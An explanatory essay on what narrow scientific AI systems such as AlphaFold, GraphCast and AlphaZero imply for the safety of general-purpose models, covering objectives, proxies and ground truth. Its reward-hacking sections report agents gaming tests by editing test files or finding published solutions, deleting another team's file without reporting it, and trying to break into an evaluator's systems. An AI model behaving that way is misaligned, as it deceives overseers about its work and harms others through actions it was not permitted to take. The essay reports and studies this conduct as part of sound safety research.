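# What Narrow Scientific AI Successes Tell Us About the Safety of General Systems

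## What is a narrow scientific system, and what is being inferred from its success?

A narrow AI system is built and trained for one kind of task, with a fixed form of input and output. Some predict the shapes of proteins, others forecast the weather or play chess, and the best match or beat every earlier method at their task. A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks without being built for each one separately. Both kinds are usually neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that a training program repeatedly adjusts to improve a score.

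Narrow scientific systems have given their operators little trouble of the kind that worries AI safety researchers. No one has reported a protein predictor deceiving a biologist, or a weather model resisting replacement by a newer one. In debates about general-purpose AI, some people take this record as reassurance that highly skilled systems can be safe, while others search the same systems for faults that might recur in larger ones.

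### Proteins, weather and games

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Measuring a single shape in a laboratory can take months. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested prediction methods on proteins whose measured structures are not yet public. Predictions rarely came close to experimental quality until 2020, when AlphaFold's second version did so on most of the contest's targets (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, *AlphaFold two years on*, 2024). The free *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, from Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, now holds more than 260 million predicted structures, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

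By the summer of 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, CASP co-founder John Moult called this "not surprising" because the company had picked a problem with a clean test of success and passed it. But many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins together with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs (2026), reported that IsoDDE, its successor to AlphaFold 3 for drug design, was more than twice as accurate on the structures least like those in the training data. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi called this "the really hard problem" in an interview with Scientific American. Outside groups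 are also continuing the original task. One of them used ESMFold2 to produce an open atlas that greatly enlarges the stock of known proteins, as Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*.

GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a learned weather model. It predicts the world's weather six hours ahead from two snapshots, the current one and one from six hours earlier. Each snapshot covers the Earth with a grid of about a million points and holds 227 numbers for each point (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, at up to 37 heights). To predict further ahead, the program uses its own output as the next input. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast and take less than a minute on one specialised chip. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained the model on 39 years of past weather and compared it with the best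 conventional single forecast, which a supercomputer produces by solving the equations of atmospheric physics. GraphCast did better on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, height and lead time.

GenCast, a later DeepMind model, produces many forecasts because a single one doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes how GenCast is trained to learn the range of weather that could follow from the previous two states. To make a forecast, it draws one possibility from that range, steps forward twelve hours and repeats the process out to fifteen days. It then starts again to produce a different forecast. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023), in *GenCast*, found the model more skilful than the leading conventional set of forecasts on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

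Both conventional benchmarks belong to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has since built its own learned model, the AIFS. It entered daily service beside the physics model on 25 February 2025 and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy per forecast (ECMWF, 2025). A year later, its errors were 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. ECMWF still needs both models, because the AIFS tended to underestimate the intensity of tropical cyclones and had a coarser grid, at 31 kilometres against 9. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Google's current model uses live satellite images and issues a new forecast every hour, with temperature on a 5-kilometre grid, according to *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our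 most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). By September, DeepMind's forecasts of hurricane tracks had been more accurate that year than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*.

Game engines turn a position into a move. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, uses a neural network that takes the board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure uses these numbers to decide which lines of play to explore, and then picks the move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program only the rules and had it play against itself. After four hours of training on several thousand chips, it played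 better chess than Stockfish, a world-champion program whose method of evaluating positions came from human experts. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

KataGo applied the same method to Go with far less computing power. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook a rival open program after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, while the rival had needed thousands of them for two weeks. Stockfish adopted neural networks, which its developers now train on positions scored by Leela, an open engine of AlphaZero's type. According to the developers, version 18 was already stronger than any human, even on old hardware. Version 19, from 2026, is up to 44 points stronger on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, and the developers report that Stockfish consistently finishes first in championships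 between engines.

### General-purpose models, agents and a few terms

Developers train general-purpose models differently, first to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of human writing, and then by rewarding them for answers and actions that people or other programs judge good. The physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that this gives models a broad range of abilities because written text contains the results of many different tasks, and a network has to learn something of those tasks to predict the text well. GPT-4, for example, acquired abilities that its developers had neither predicted nor intended.

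An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a computer or the internet. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. The same language model can serve as a chatbot or as the core of an agent. When a program crashes, a chatbot explains the problem and the user decides what to do, while a coding agent opens the files, changes them, runs the program and tries again if it still fails.

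Debates about the safety of such systems use a handful of terms that apply, with more or less strain, to narrow systems as well.

A system's *objective* is the quantity it is trained to raise or lower. GraphCast is trained to lower the average squared difference between the weather it predicts and the weather on record. AlphaZero's training uses the result of each game.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Squared error, for example, stands in for how well a forecast helps someone decide whether to cancel a ferry. A model can improve on the proxy without becoming more useful. Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast for accuracy several days ahead made its long-range forecasts blurry, because a smeared-out storm has a lower squared error than a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place. Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes the same smoothing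 across the first generation of learned weather models.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for every automatic test that its program passes. If the agent rewrites the tests so that any program passes them, it earns a perfect score even if its program is broken. GraphCast's blur at most loosely resembles this, because a blurred forecast does have a smaller error and gives the user some accurate information about the uncertainty.

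*Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. An assistant told to clear duplicates out of a folder is aligned with its user on that occasion if it deletes only duplicates. Aguirre points out that the definition leaves open whose intentions count. People use "aligned" both for a system that always obeys its user and for one that serves the wider public and sometimes refuses the user.

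*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop or correct it. A clear example would be an agent that kept working from a copy on someone else's server after its operators ordered it to stop.

*Misuse* is harm that a person causes by deliberately using a system for a bad end. A chess player who consults Stockfish on a hidden phone is misusing it in a small way. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the more serious example of a general-purpose system that could substantially help someone carry out cyberattacks. Misuse can happen even when a system is aligned with its user, because the system may be doing exactly what that user asked.

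### Several properties under one word

"Narrow" sounds like a single property. In practice people use it for several, and the systems above pull them apart.

One possible criterion for narrowness is training on a single task. Some people have called language models narrow because their basic training consists of predicting words. Aguirre disagrees, because predicting text involves so many other tasks that the resulting system is broad. Training on one task therefore does not guarantee a narrow system. A general algorithm can also produce narrow systems. Silver and colleagues ran AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go with almost identical settings, but they trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess cannot play Go. The distinction is hard to apply even in Aguirre's own table of examples, which lists chess programs under narrow AI and MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero,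 under general-purpose AI.

Another candidate is predictability. Aguirre distinguishes the predictability of a system's results from that of its scope and behaviour. Everyone knows Stockfish's next move will be a chess move, but in a hard position nobody can predict which one, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. On this account, a narrow system, like ordinary software, has a predictable range of activity but unpredictable results, whereas even the range of a general-purpose model is uncertain.

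Aguirre compares whole systems by three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it covers and how well it adapts to new ones) and intelligence (how competent it is at those tasks). Each is a matter of degree, and a system can be high on one and low on the others. Four familiar kinds of system rate roughly as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
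|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Almost none: it returns a structure and stops | Very low | Very high at its task |
| Chess engine | Complete within the game, none outside it | Very low | Far above any human at its task |
| Chatbot | Low: the user acts on the answer | High | Uneven, expert in many subjects |
| Coding agent | High: it acts on files and programs for long stretches | High | Uneven, often expert in software |

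The chess engine is hard to classify because autonomy seems to combine two things, how little supervision a system works under and how far its actions reach. No human approves the engine's moves, so by the first measure it is as autonomous as a system can be, and Aguirre does speak of superhuman "agents" for chess and Go. But its reach is very small, since it can only make legal moves on a board.

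Aguirre holds that the great dangers and rewards come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and so argues for developing powerful tools that don't combine all three. His scheme leaves out at least two differences that may matter just as much. AlphaFold was trained on laboratory measurements, while a language model is trained on people's writing, including what they write about persuading, cheating and hiding. Biologists can also check a predicted structure against the real one, but there is no comparable way to check a business plan. AlphaFold differs from a coding agent in all of these respects, so someone who says "AlphaFold is safe because it is narrow" could be attributing its safety to any of them, and the different readings lead to different predictions about general systems.

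General-purpose systems can also produce narrow scientific results. When a general-purpose model proves a mathematical theorem, a proof-checking program can verify the proof line by line, at least as strictly as an experiment can check a protein structure, but the same model can also write a phishing email. Some products combine the two kinds of system. Google, for example, delivers WeatherNext 3's forecasts through Gemini, its general-purpose chatbot, among other products. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline saying that AI has made a scientific advance which kind of system was responsible, or whether the safety record of one kind is evidence about the other.

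### Four inferences

People draw at least four conclusions from the success of narrow systems, often together. These conclusions rest on different evidence, and one can consistently accept one and reject another.

The most reassuring inference is that superhuman skill can be harmless, and that general skill can therefore be harmless too. Stockfish plays chess better than any human, and about the worst result has been cheating. This is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence is dangerous by itself, at any task and in any form. Extending the inference to an agent requires assuming that the agent would also have whatever keeps Stockfish harmless, or that developers could add it.

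A more pessimistic inference is based on the failures of narrow systems. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, chosen because it was the strongest Go program available to the public that year. The attacking program was built on KataGo's own design, and it won. The argument is that if a system can be superhuman in ordinary play and still lose to an opponent that looks for its weak spots, then general-purpose models will have similar weak spots, with more at stake than a board game. This assumes that the weakness comes from something the two kinds of system share, such as the way neural networks learn, and has little to do with Go in particular.

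Engineers are more likely to infer that the methods that keep narrow systems reliable will also work for general ones. The protein field has its blind contest, and AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a predicted structure so that biologists know which parts to distrust. Stockfish 19 checks every position it receives and shuts down if the position is invalid. These are good practices, but each depends on something in its domain. A blind contest requires a correct answer that the entrants have not seen, and Stockfish's check works because the rules of chess determine which positions are valid. The inference assumes that general systems offer something similar to rely on, or that engineers can find substitutes.

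The last inference is about the benefits that general systems would bring in return for the risk. Free protein structures and cheap, accurate forecasts clearly benefit the public, and many people take them as an early sign of those benefits, and so as a reason to build general systems. DeepMind's mission, which Aguirre quotes, was "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". Aguirre values the same benefits but wants to get them from tools that stay under human control. The disagreement depends on the factual question of how much of the hoped-for science requires a general system and how much could come from more systems like AlphaFold.

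## How precisely can the goal be written down?

A common explanation for the good record of narrow systems is that engineers can write down these systems' goals in full, while nobody can do the same for "be a good assistant". The objective measures exactly what people want in some narrow systems but is only a proxy in others, and it can be hard to tell which while a system is working well.

### The result of a game

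Write p for the move probabilities that AlphaZero's network returns, and v for its estimate of the final result. Silver and colleagues trained the network to lower this quantity:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the game's result, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. Suppose the network gives v = 0.6 for some position. The term is 0.4², or 0.16, if the player wins and 1.6², or 2.56, if the player loses, so training corrects the weights much more strongly after a loss. Over many games, v settles near the average result from positions of that kind.

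The second term concerns the choice of move. Before each move, the search procedure explores the position, and π is the share of its effort that goes to each possible move. The network's p is an initial estimate, and π is a better-informed one made after some calculation. If the search gives three moves 70%, 20% and 10%, while p gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the term is 0.99. It would fall to 0.80, its lowest possible value, if p matched π exactly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that this term pushes p to fit the choices that the search makes. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces a better target.

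The last term is unrelated to chess and discourages large weights, which tend to appear when a network memorises chance features of its training games. Here θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a constant that sets how much this sum counts.

Only z, the game's result, comes from outside the program, and the rules of chess determine it completely. A short piece of code can check whether the final position is checkmate or a draw without human judgment. Since the result is also what a chess player cares about, the objective contains the goal itself rather than a proxy for it.

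Even in chess, writing down the goal requires choosing how much a draw is worth. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, maximised the probability of winning, on the assumption that every game ends in a win or a loss. Chess has draws, so Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero maximise the expected result instead, with a draw halfway between a win and a loss. That suits ordinary tournament scoring, but it is slightly wrong for a player who must win the last round to take the title, because a draw is then as bad as a loss. This is trivial to fix by scoring draws as −1, the same as losses, and training again.

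A system can fail to reach its goal even when the goal is defined exactly. KataGo also learned from the results of games, and it still lost to the attacking program described earlier. The fault was in how KataGo played, so a better definition of winning wouldn't have fixed it.

### A measured protein

Proteins have no rulebook, so AlphaFold 2's objective compares each prediction with a structure that a laboratory has measured. The central part is called the frame-aligned point error. Lee, Won and colleagues (2023), in *DeepFold*, which describes a modified AlphaFold 2, give it for one residue i and one atom j (a residue is a single amino acid in the protein's chain):

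error = min(‖Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ − T\*ᵢ⁻¹x\*ⱼ‖, 10 Å)

The stars mark the measured structure. A protein in water has no top or front, so comparing raw coordinates would be meaningless. Each residue therefore gets its own frame, T, which records where it sits and which way it faces. Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ is the position of atom j as seen from residue i, for example "twelve ångströms ahead and three to the left". (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.) The formula gives the distance between that position and the corresponding one in the measured structure, and training averages the result over many pairs of residues and atoms.

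With the cap at 10 Å, an atom 3 Å out of place counts as 3, and an atom 40 Å out of place counts as 10. If a protein has two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, a prediction might get both parts right but the angle between them wrong. Without the cap, the large errors across the link would outweigh the information about the parts themselves. The cap is therefore sensible, but it treats errors above 10 Å as no worse than an error of 10 Å, and a biologist who needs to know the angle might disagree.

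AlphaFold 2's full objective adds several more terms, each with a weight that its engineers chose. Lee and colleagues list weights including 2.0 for a task based on the sequences of related proteins, 1.0 for a penalty on physically impossible geometry, and 0.01 for the accuracy of the model's own confidence score. The weights don't follow from biology, and other groups have changed the objective. Lee's team, for example, made errors between nearby atoms count more than errors between distant ones, and found the two constants this required by trying many values.

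The team also changed the scoring of side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone. A side chain can rotate around up to four bonds in a row, so a mistake at the first bond misplaces everything beyond it, even if the later angles are correct. The new formula counts an error at one bond when it scores the later bonds too. In the 2022 round of the CASP contest, DeepFold came fourth of 132 groups, with a median backbone score of 88.64 against 85.88 for AlphaFold 2. The new objective can't be credited with the whole gain over AlphaFold 2, because the team also changed how it found similar known structures and added a final refinement step.

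All of these formulas are limited because they treat one measured structure as the right answer. Most of AlphaFold's training structures come from crystals, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues mention a long-standing argument over how well a protein packed into a crystal represents the same protein in a cell. In one comparison they describe, AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from the measured structure by 1.0 Å, while two measured structures of the same protein, crystallised in different arrangements, typically differed by 0.6 Å. No predictor can be much more exact than 0.6 Å, because the target itself is uncertain by about that amount.

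A larger omission is that the formula ignores motion. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues ran AlphaFold on nearly every human protein. They cite an estimate that between 37% and 50% of the residues in human proteins are disordered, meaning that they have no single fixed shape, so a formula that compares two shapes has no correct shape to use as its reference. They also noticed that some predictions disagreed with the laboratory structure but looked like plausible alternative shapes of the same protein. A comparison with a single crystal structure counts such a shape as an error even if the protein does adopt it.

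AlphaFold's objective also leaves out what a protein does. A mutation that swaps one amino acid can stop an enzyme working while hardly moving its atoms, so a measure of geometric error would barely detect it. Kovalevskiy and colleagues at DeepMind list the effects of such mutations among AlphaFold's limitations. A later system, AlphaMissense, builds on AlphaFold to classify human mutations by whether they are likely to cause disease.

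For the shape of a stable protein, however, the proxy has held up well. AlphaFold was trained mostly on crystal structures, but its predictions are often accurate outside crystals too. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a study of 904 human proteins whose structures other researchers had measured in solution, which is closer to natural conditions than a crystal. AlphaFold's structure fitted the solution data significantly better than the laboratory's for 30% of the proteins, and the laboratory's fitted significantly better for 2%.

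### Rain on two towns

Weather forecasters always find out what happened, but they still have to decide how to score a forecast against it. GraphCast's objective is squared error, and a little algebra shows what that rewards. Let Y be tomorrow's rainfall, which is uncertain, with an average of m over all the ways the weather might turn out. For a forecast f, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

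E(Y − f)² = E(Y − m)² + (m − f)²

The first part is the variability of the weather, which no forecast can change. The second is zero only when f = m. A system trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average is not a possible outcome.

Suppose a storm will drop 80 mm of rain on either town A or town B, with equal chances, and leave the other dry. A forecast of 40 mm for both towns is off by 40 mm in each either way, so its squared error is 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200. A forecast of 80 mm for one town and none for the other is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is off by 80 mm in both towns and its squared error is 12,800, so its expected squared error is 6,400. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore tend to forecast 40 mm for both towns, even though that outcome is impossible.

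Forecasting no rain anywhere also scores 6,400, because one town gets 80 mm that wasn't forecast. So a forecaster who predicts the storm but has to guess its path scores no better than one who misses the storm.

The averaged forecast is still useful to someone managing a reservoir fed by both towns, because the total is right. But if the drains in each town overflow at 60 mm, neither town gets a warning, although one of them is certain to flood.

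A better approach is to issue several forecasts and score them as a set. Many forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score, in which lower is better:

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the rainfall that occurs, and X and X′ are independent random draws from a set of forecasts, called an ensemble. The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the truth. The second rewards spread. Suppose the ensemble for town A is {0, 80}. Whether 0 or 80 mm falls, one member is exactly right and the other is off by 80, so the first term is 40. Two random draws pick different members half the time, so they are 40 apart on average, and the second term is half of that, 20. The score is 40 − 20 = 20. A single forecast of 40 mm is off by 40 and has no spread, so it scores 40.

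Even with the credit for spread, the best strategy is to report the real odds rather than a vaguer forecast. Suppose a fraction q of the ensemble forecasts 80 mm and the rest forecasts none. The score is 80(1 − q)² if the storm hits the town and 80q² if it misses. If the true chance of a hit is p, the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

If this score is computed separately for each place, it also fails to measure whether places flood together. An ensemble in which the storm hits either A or B gets the same score at each town as one in which both towns flood or neither does. The difference would matter a great deal to the reservoir manager, because only the second ensemble includes a day with 160 mm.

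In practice this has mattered less than one might expect. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, the DeepMind paper mentioned earlier, introduces a successor to GenCast that learned from scores for individual locations and still produced realistic patterns across whole regions. The network's design probably helps, because each forecast starts from one small set of random numbers that affects the whole map, which makes it hard to vary the weather in one town independently of the next. ECMWF trained the ensemble version of the AIFS on a close variant of the same score. Its individual forecasts keep their detail at long range instead of fading into an average, and for most variables they are more accurate than the physics-based ensemble.

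### Ratings and tests

For a general-purpose model there is usually nothing like y or z. If a user asks whether to accept a job offer, no measurement will later reveal the correct reply. Developers therefore ask people to compare two answers, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives every answer a number r, and the standard formula links those numbers to the comparisons:

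P(people prefer a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts an even split. If a leads by 1 point, it predicts that about 73% of people will prefer a, and if a leads by 3 points, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over many thousands of comparisons. This quantity is 0.31 when the chosen answer is a point ahead and 1.31 when it is a point behind, and the correction is larger in the second case.

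Apart from the units, this is the formula behind chess players' Elo ratings, but a reward model uses it to summarise which answer somebody liked rather than who won a game.

The developers then train the language model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most methods also subtract a penalty if the language model drifts too far from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those that people compared and can badly overrate unfamiliar ones. If a language model produces a thousand answers and training favours the one with the highest score, that score will tend to be an overestimate. AlphaZero needs no such penalty because the rules of the game determine whether it has won, however strange its moves were.

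Some errors are already in the comparisons. People prefer what looks good in the minute or two they spend on it, so a confident, fluent answer can beat a correct one. They also disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers to a question and 40% like long ones. The reward model scores short answers 0.4 points higher, and a language model that simply maximised the reward would then give everyone the short answer, including the 40% who prefer long ones.

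Automatic tests let developers reward a model without relying on taste. A program earns 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and a mathematical answer earns 1 if it matches the known solution. Computers can run these checks millions of times, and a model can keep improving after its work becomes too hard for a human rater to judge.

Tests can have loopholes, however. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that developers who use rewards of this kind must design their tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that happen to score well. For example, if the tests for a function that should recognise prime numbers try only 7, 10 and 13, a program that has memorised those three answers will pass. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems in which an agent could easily cheat in this way or by editing the file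 containing the tests. They tried several ways of catching the cheating. The best was to use a general-purpose language model as a judge, which was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and extra tests that the agent had never seen added very little.

Even a perfect set of tests covers only part of what a customer wants from software. The software also has to be secure, and other programmers have to be able to understand it later. A developer could write tests for some of these qualities and ask people to rate the rest, but the reward would still be a proxy for what the customer wants.

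### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking depends on gaps in a proxy, so how often agents do it roughly indicates how much those gaps matter. The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan runs agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in each scenario in which the agent cheated, and averages those shares. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds details of the method and figures for more of the 20 models. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

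| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The four models in the test with freely downloadable weights fell between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences in the table mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the full range, from under 1% to over 60%, is far too wide to be noise, which shows that training a capable agent doesn't have to produce frequent cheating.

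The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view with harder tasks and slightly older models. In its cybersecurity tests, an agent has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The flag can be checked as exactly as checkmate, but finding it is still a proxy for what AISI wants to know, which is whether the agent can break in by the permitted route. An agent can also find flags by searching the internet for published solutions or by attacking the machine that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried shortcuts of this kind. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these as minimum figures because the language model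 that searched the records for cheating may have missed some cases.

Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, and AISI concludes that the details of a model's training strongly influence them. One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. An agent scored only on success gets no credit for reporting that a task can't be done.

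*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, reports the highest overall figures. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but legitimately solved only 26.1%, and some models' scores were up to five times too high. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating, including one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of the records. The studies covered different models and counted different things. Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of successes, while the figures from Gray Swan and AISI are shares of all runs, so they can't be combined into a single trend. The studies do agree that most current agents sometimes cheat, and that the rate depends heavily on the model and the task.

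### Are narrow goals fully specified?

Of the three scientific and game-playing objectives, only AlphaZero's contains the whole goal. The other two are proxies, and engineers have already had to revise both. How precisely a goal can be written down depends more on the task than on whether the system is narrow or general. For example, a general-purpose model that has to prove a given theorem in a form that a proof-checking program accepts has a goal as exact as checkmate.

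The goals of AlphaFold and GraphCast were incompletely specified, and the gaps led to misplaced side chains and blurred rain. These errors made the output less useful, but nobody was hurt by a loophole that a system had found in its own scoring. This weakens the simplest version of the reassuring argument, that these systems were harmless because their goals were fully specified. Gaps in an agent's goal are more dangerous partly because the agent can act on its surroundings. For example, an agent asked to beat a chess engine may alter the game's files.

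A better case for the narrow systems is that their proxies are easy to inspect. Developers can work out on paper, before training, that squared error favours the average. The resulting blur is also visible on a map, and a different formula removes it. A reward model, by contrast, is a large network, and developers can't work out algebraically which answers it would score highest. They mostly find out by training a language model on it and studying the results.

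Spelling out the rules more fully reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and a stricter version of the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more under at least one of the new instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system itself. Better training seems to do more than better instructions. In Gray Swan's table, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, though that comparison covers only the loopholes in 25 scenarios. For the two towns, a forecaster can prove that reporting the true odds gives the best possible score, but no one has a comparable proof that honest work is the best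 way for an agent to earn its reward.

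## How do people find out that an output is wrong?

A gap between a system's objective and what people want does less damage if someone notices the errors it causes. To notice them, people need ground truth, an independent fact they can check an output against, such as the weather that occurred. Even for narrow systems, ground truth may be available immediately or only after months, and getting it may take almost no effort or a lot of laboratory work.

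### Games, forecasts and proofs

Chess is the easiest case to check. Any computer can apply the rules to determine the result of a finished game, so engine developers can play thousands of games between an old version and a new one before they accept a change. But players can't tell from the result which move lost the game, so they usually look for it with a stronger engine, which may also be wrong. Exact answers exist only for positions with at most seven pieces, for which programmers have worked out every continuation and stored the results in tables.

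People can check a weather forecast against observations once the forecast day arrives. Weather services already run ground stations, balloons and satellites, so scoring forecasts costs little extra, and outsiders with the same data can repeat the calculations. But not every one of GraphCast's million grid points has an instrument. Weather centres fill the gaps by combining observations with a short physics-based forecast, so the official record of the weather is partly calculated. Forecasters therefore also score their models against raw readings from individual stations.

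One day's weather can't show that a forecast of a 30% chance of rain was wrong. Forecasters collect all the days on which a system gave 30% and count how many were wet. If it rained on 62 days out of 200, the figure was about right, but if it rained on 100, the system badly underestimated the chance of rain. A system whose stated chances match the observed frequencies is *calibrated*. A system can be calibrated without being useful, for example by giving the local average chance of rain every day.

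The best-known proof checker in mathematics is Lean. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each step follows logically from earlier ones, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. But the program can't check whether the formal theorem means what mathematicians intended, so someone who understands the subject still has to read the definitions. For instance, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative ones, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. A careless user could therefore prove that a − b is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

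For a hard theorem, this reading can take serious work. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). The committee also complained that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). A proof checker could not have detected this problem, because missing acknowledgements don't affect whether a proof is valid.

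### A blind contest for proteins

Checking a predicted protein structure takes laboratory work, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues point out that experiments can't keep pace with the number of newly discovered sequences. The CASP contest avoids extra experiments by using structures that laboratories were about to publish anyway. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how laboratories tell the organisers about a structure before releasing it, the organisers publish only the amino acid sequence, and research groups submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structure without knowing who made each one.

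Under the rules in CASP (2026), the organisers' guide to that year's round, assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and contestants may not contact them directly. The first sequences came out at the end of April and the results at the end of November, so contestants waited between three and seven months for their results.

CASP is a large undertaking, but it tests predictions on only a small sample of structures. *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14* reports that laboratories offered 84 sequences for the 2020 round, in which AlphaFold 2 became famous. According to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions in 2024 for 101 targets, which came from 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries. The AlphaFold database holds more than two million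 times as many structures as there were targets in that round.

The main score is the average of the percentages of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions when the prediction is laid over the measured structure. For single proteins, the median score of the best predictions passed 90 out of 100 in 2020 and has barely risen since. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the predictions have reached the limit set by experimental uncertainty. In the 2024 round, an assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to three of the measured structures. Researchers can therefore learn little more about single-protein prediction from the contest.

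It is much more informative about harder tasks. Some developers had claimed that they had solved the prediction of RNA and DNA shapes, but the 2024 results showed that neural networks were usually no better than older methods, and that both failed badly unless someone had already measured a similar structure. The groups also did poorly at predicting how strongly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein, and giving them the measured structure of the bound pair did not help.

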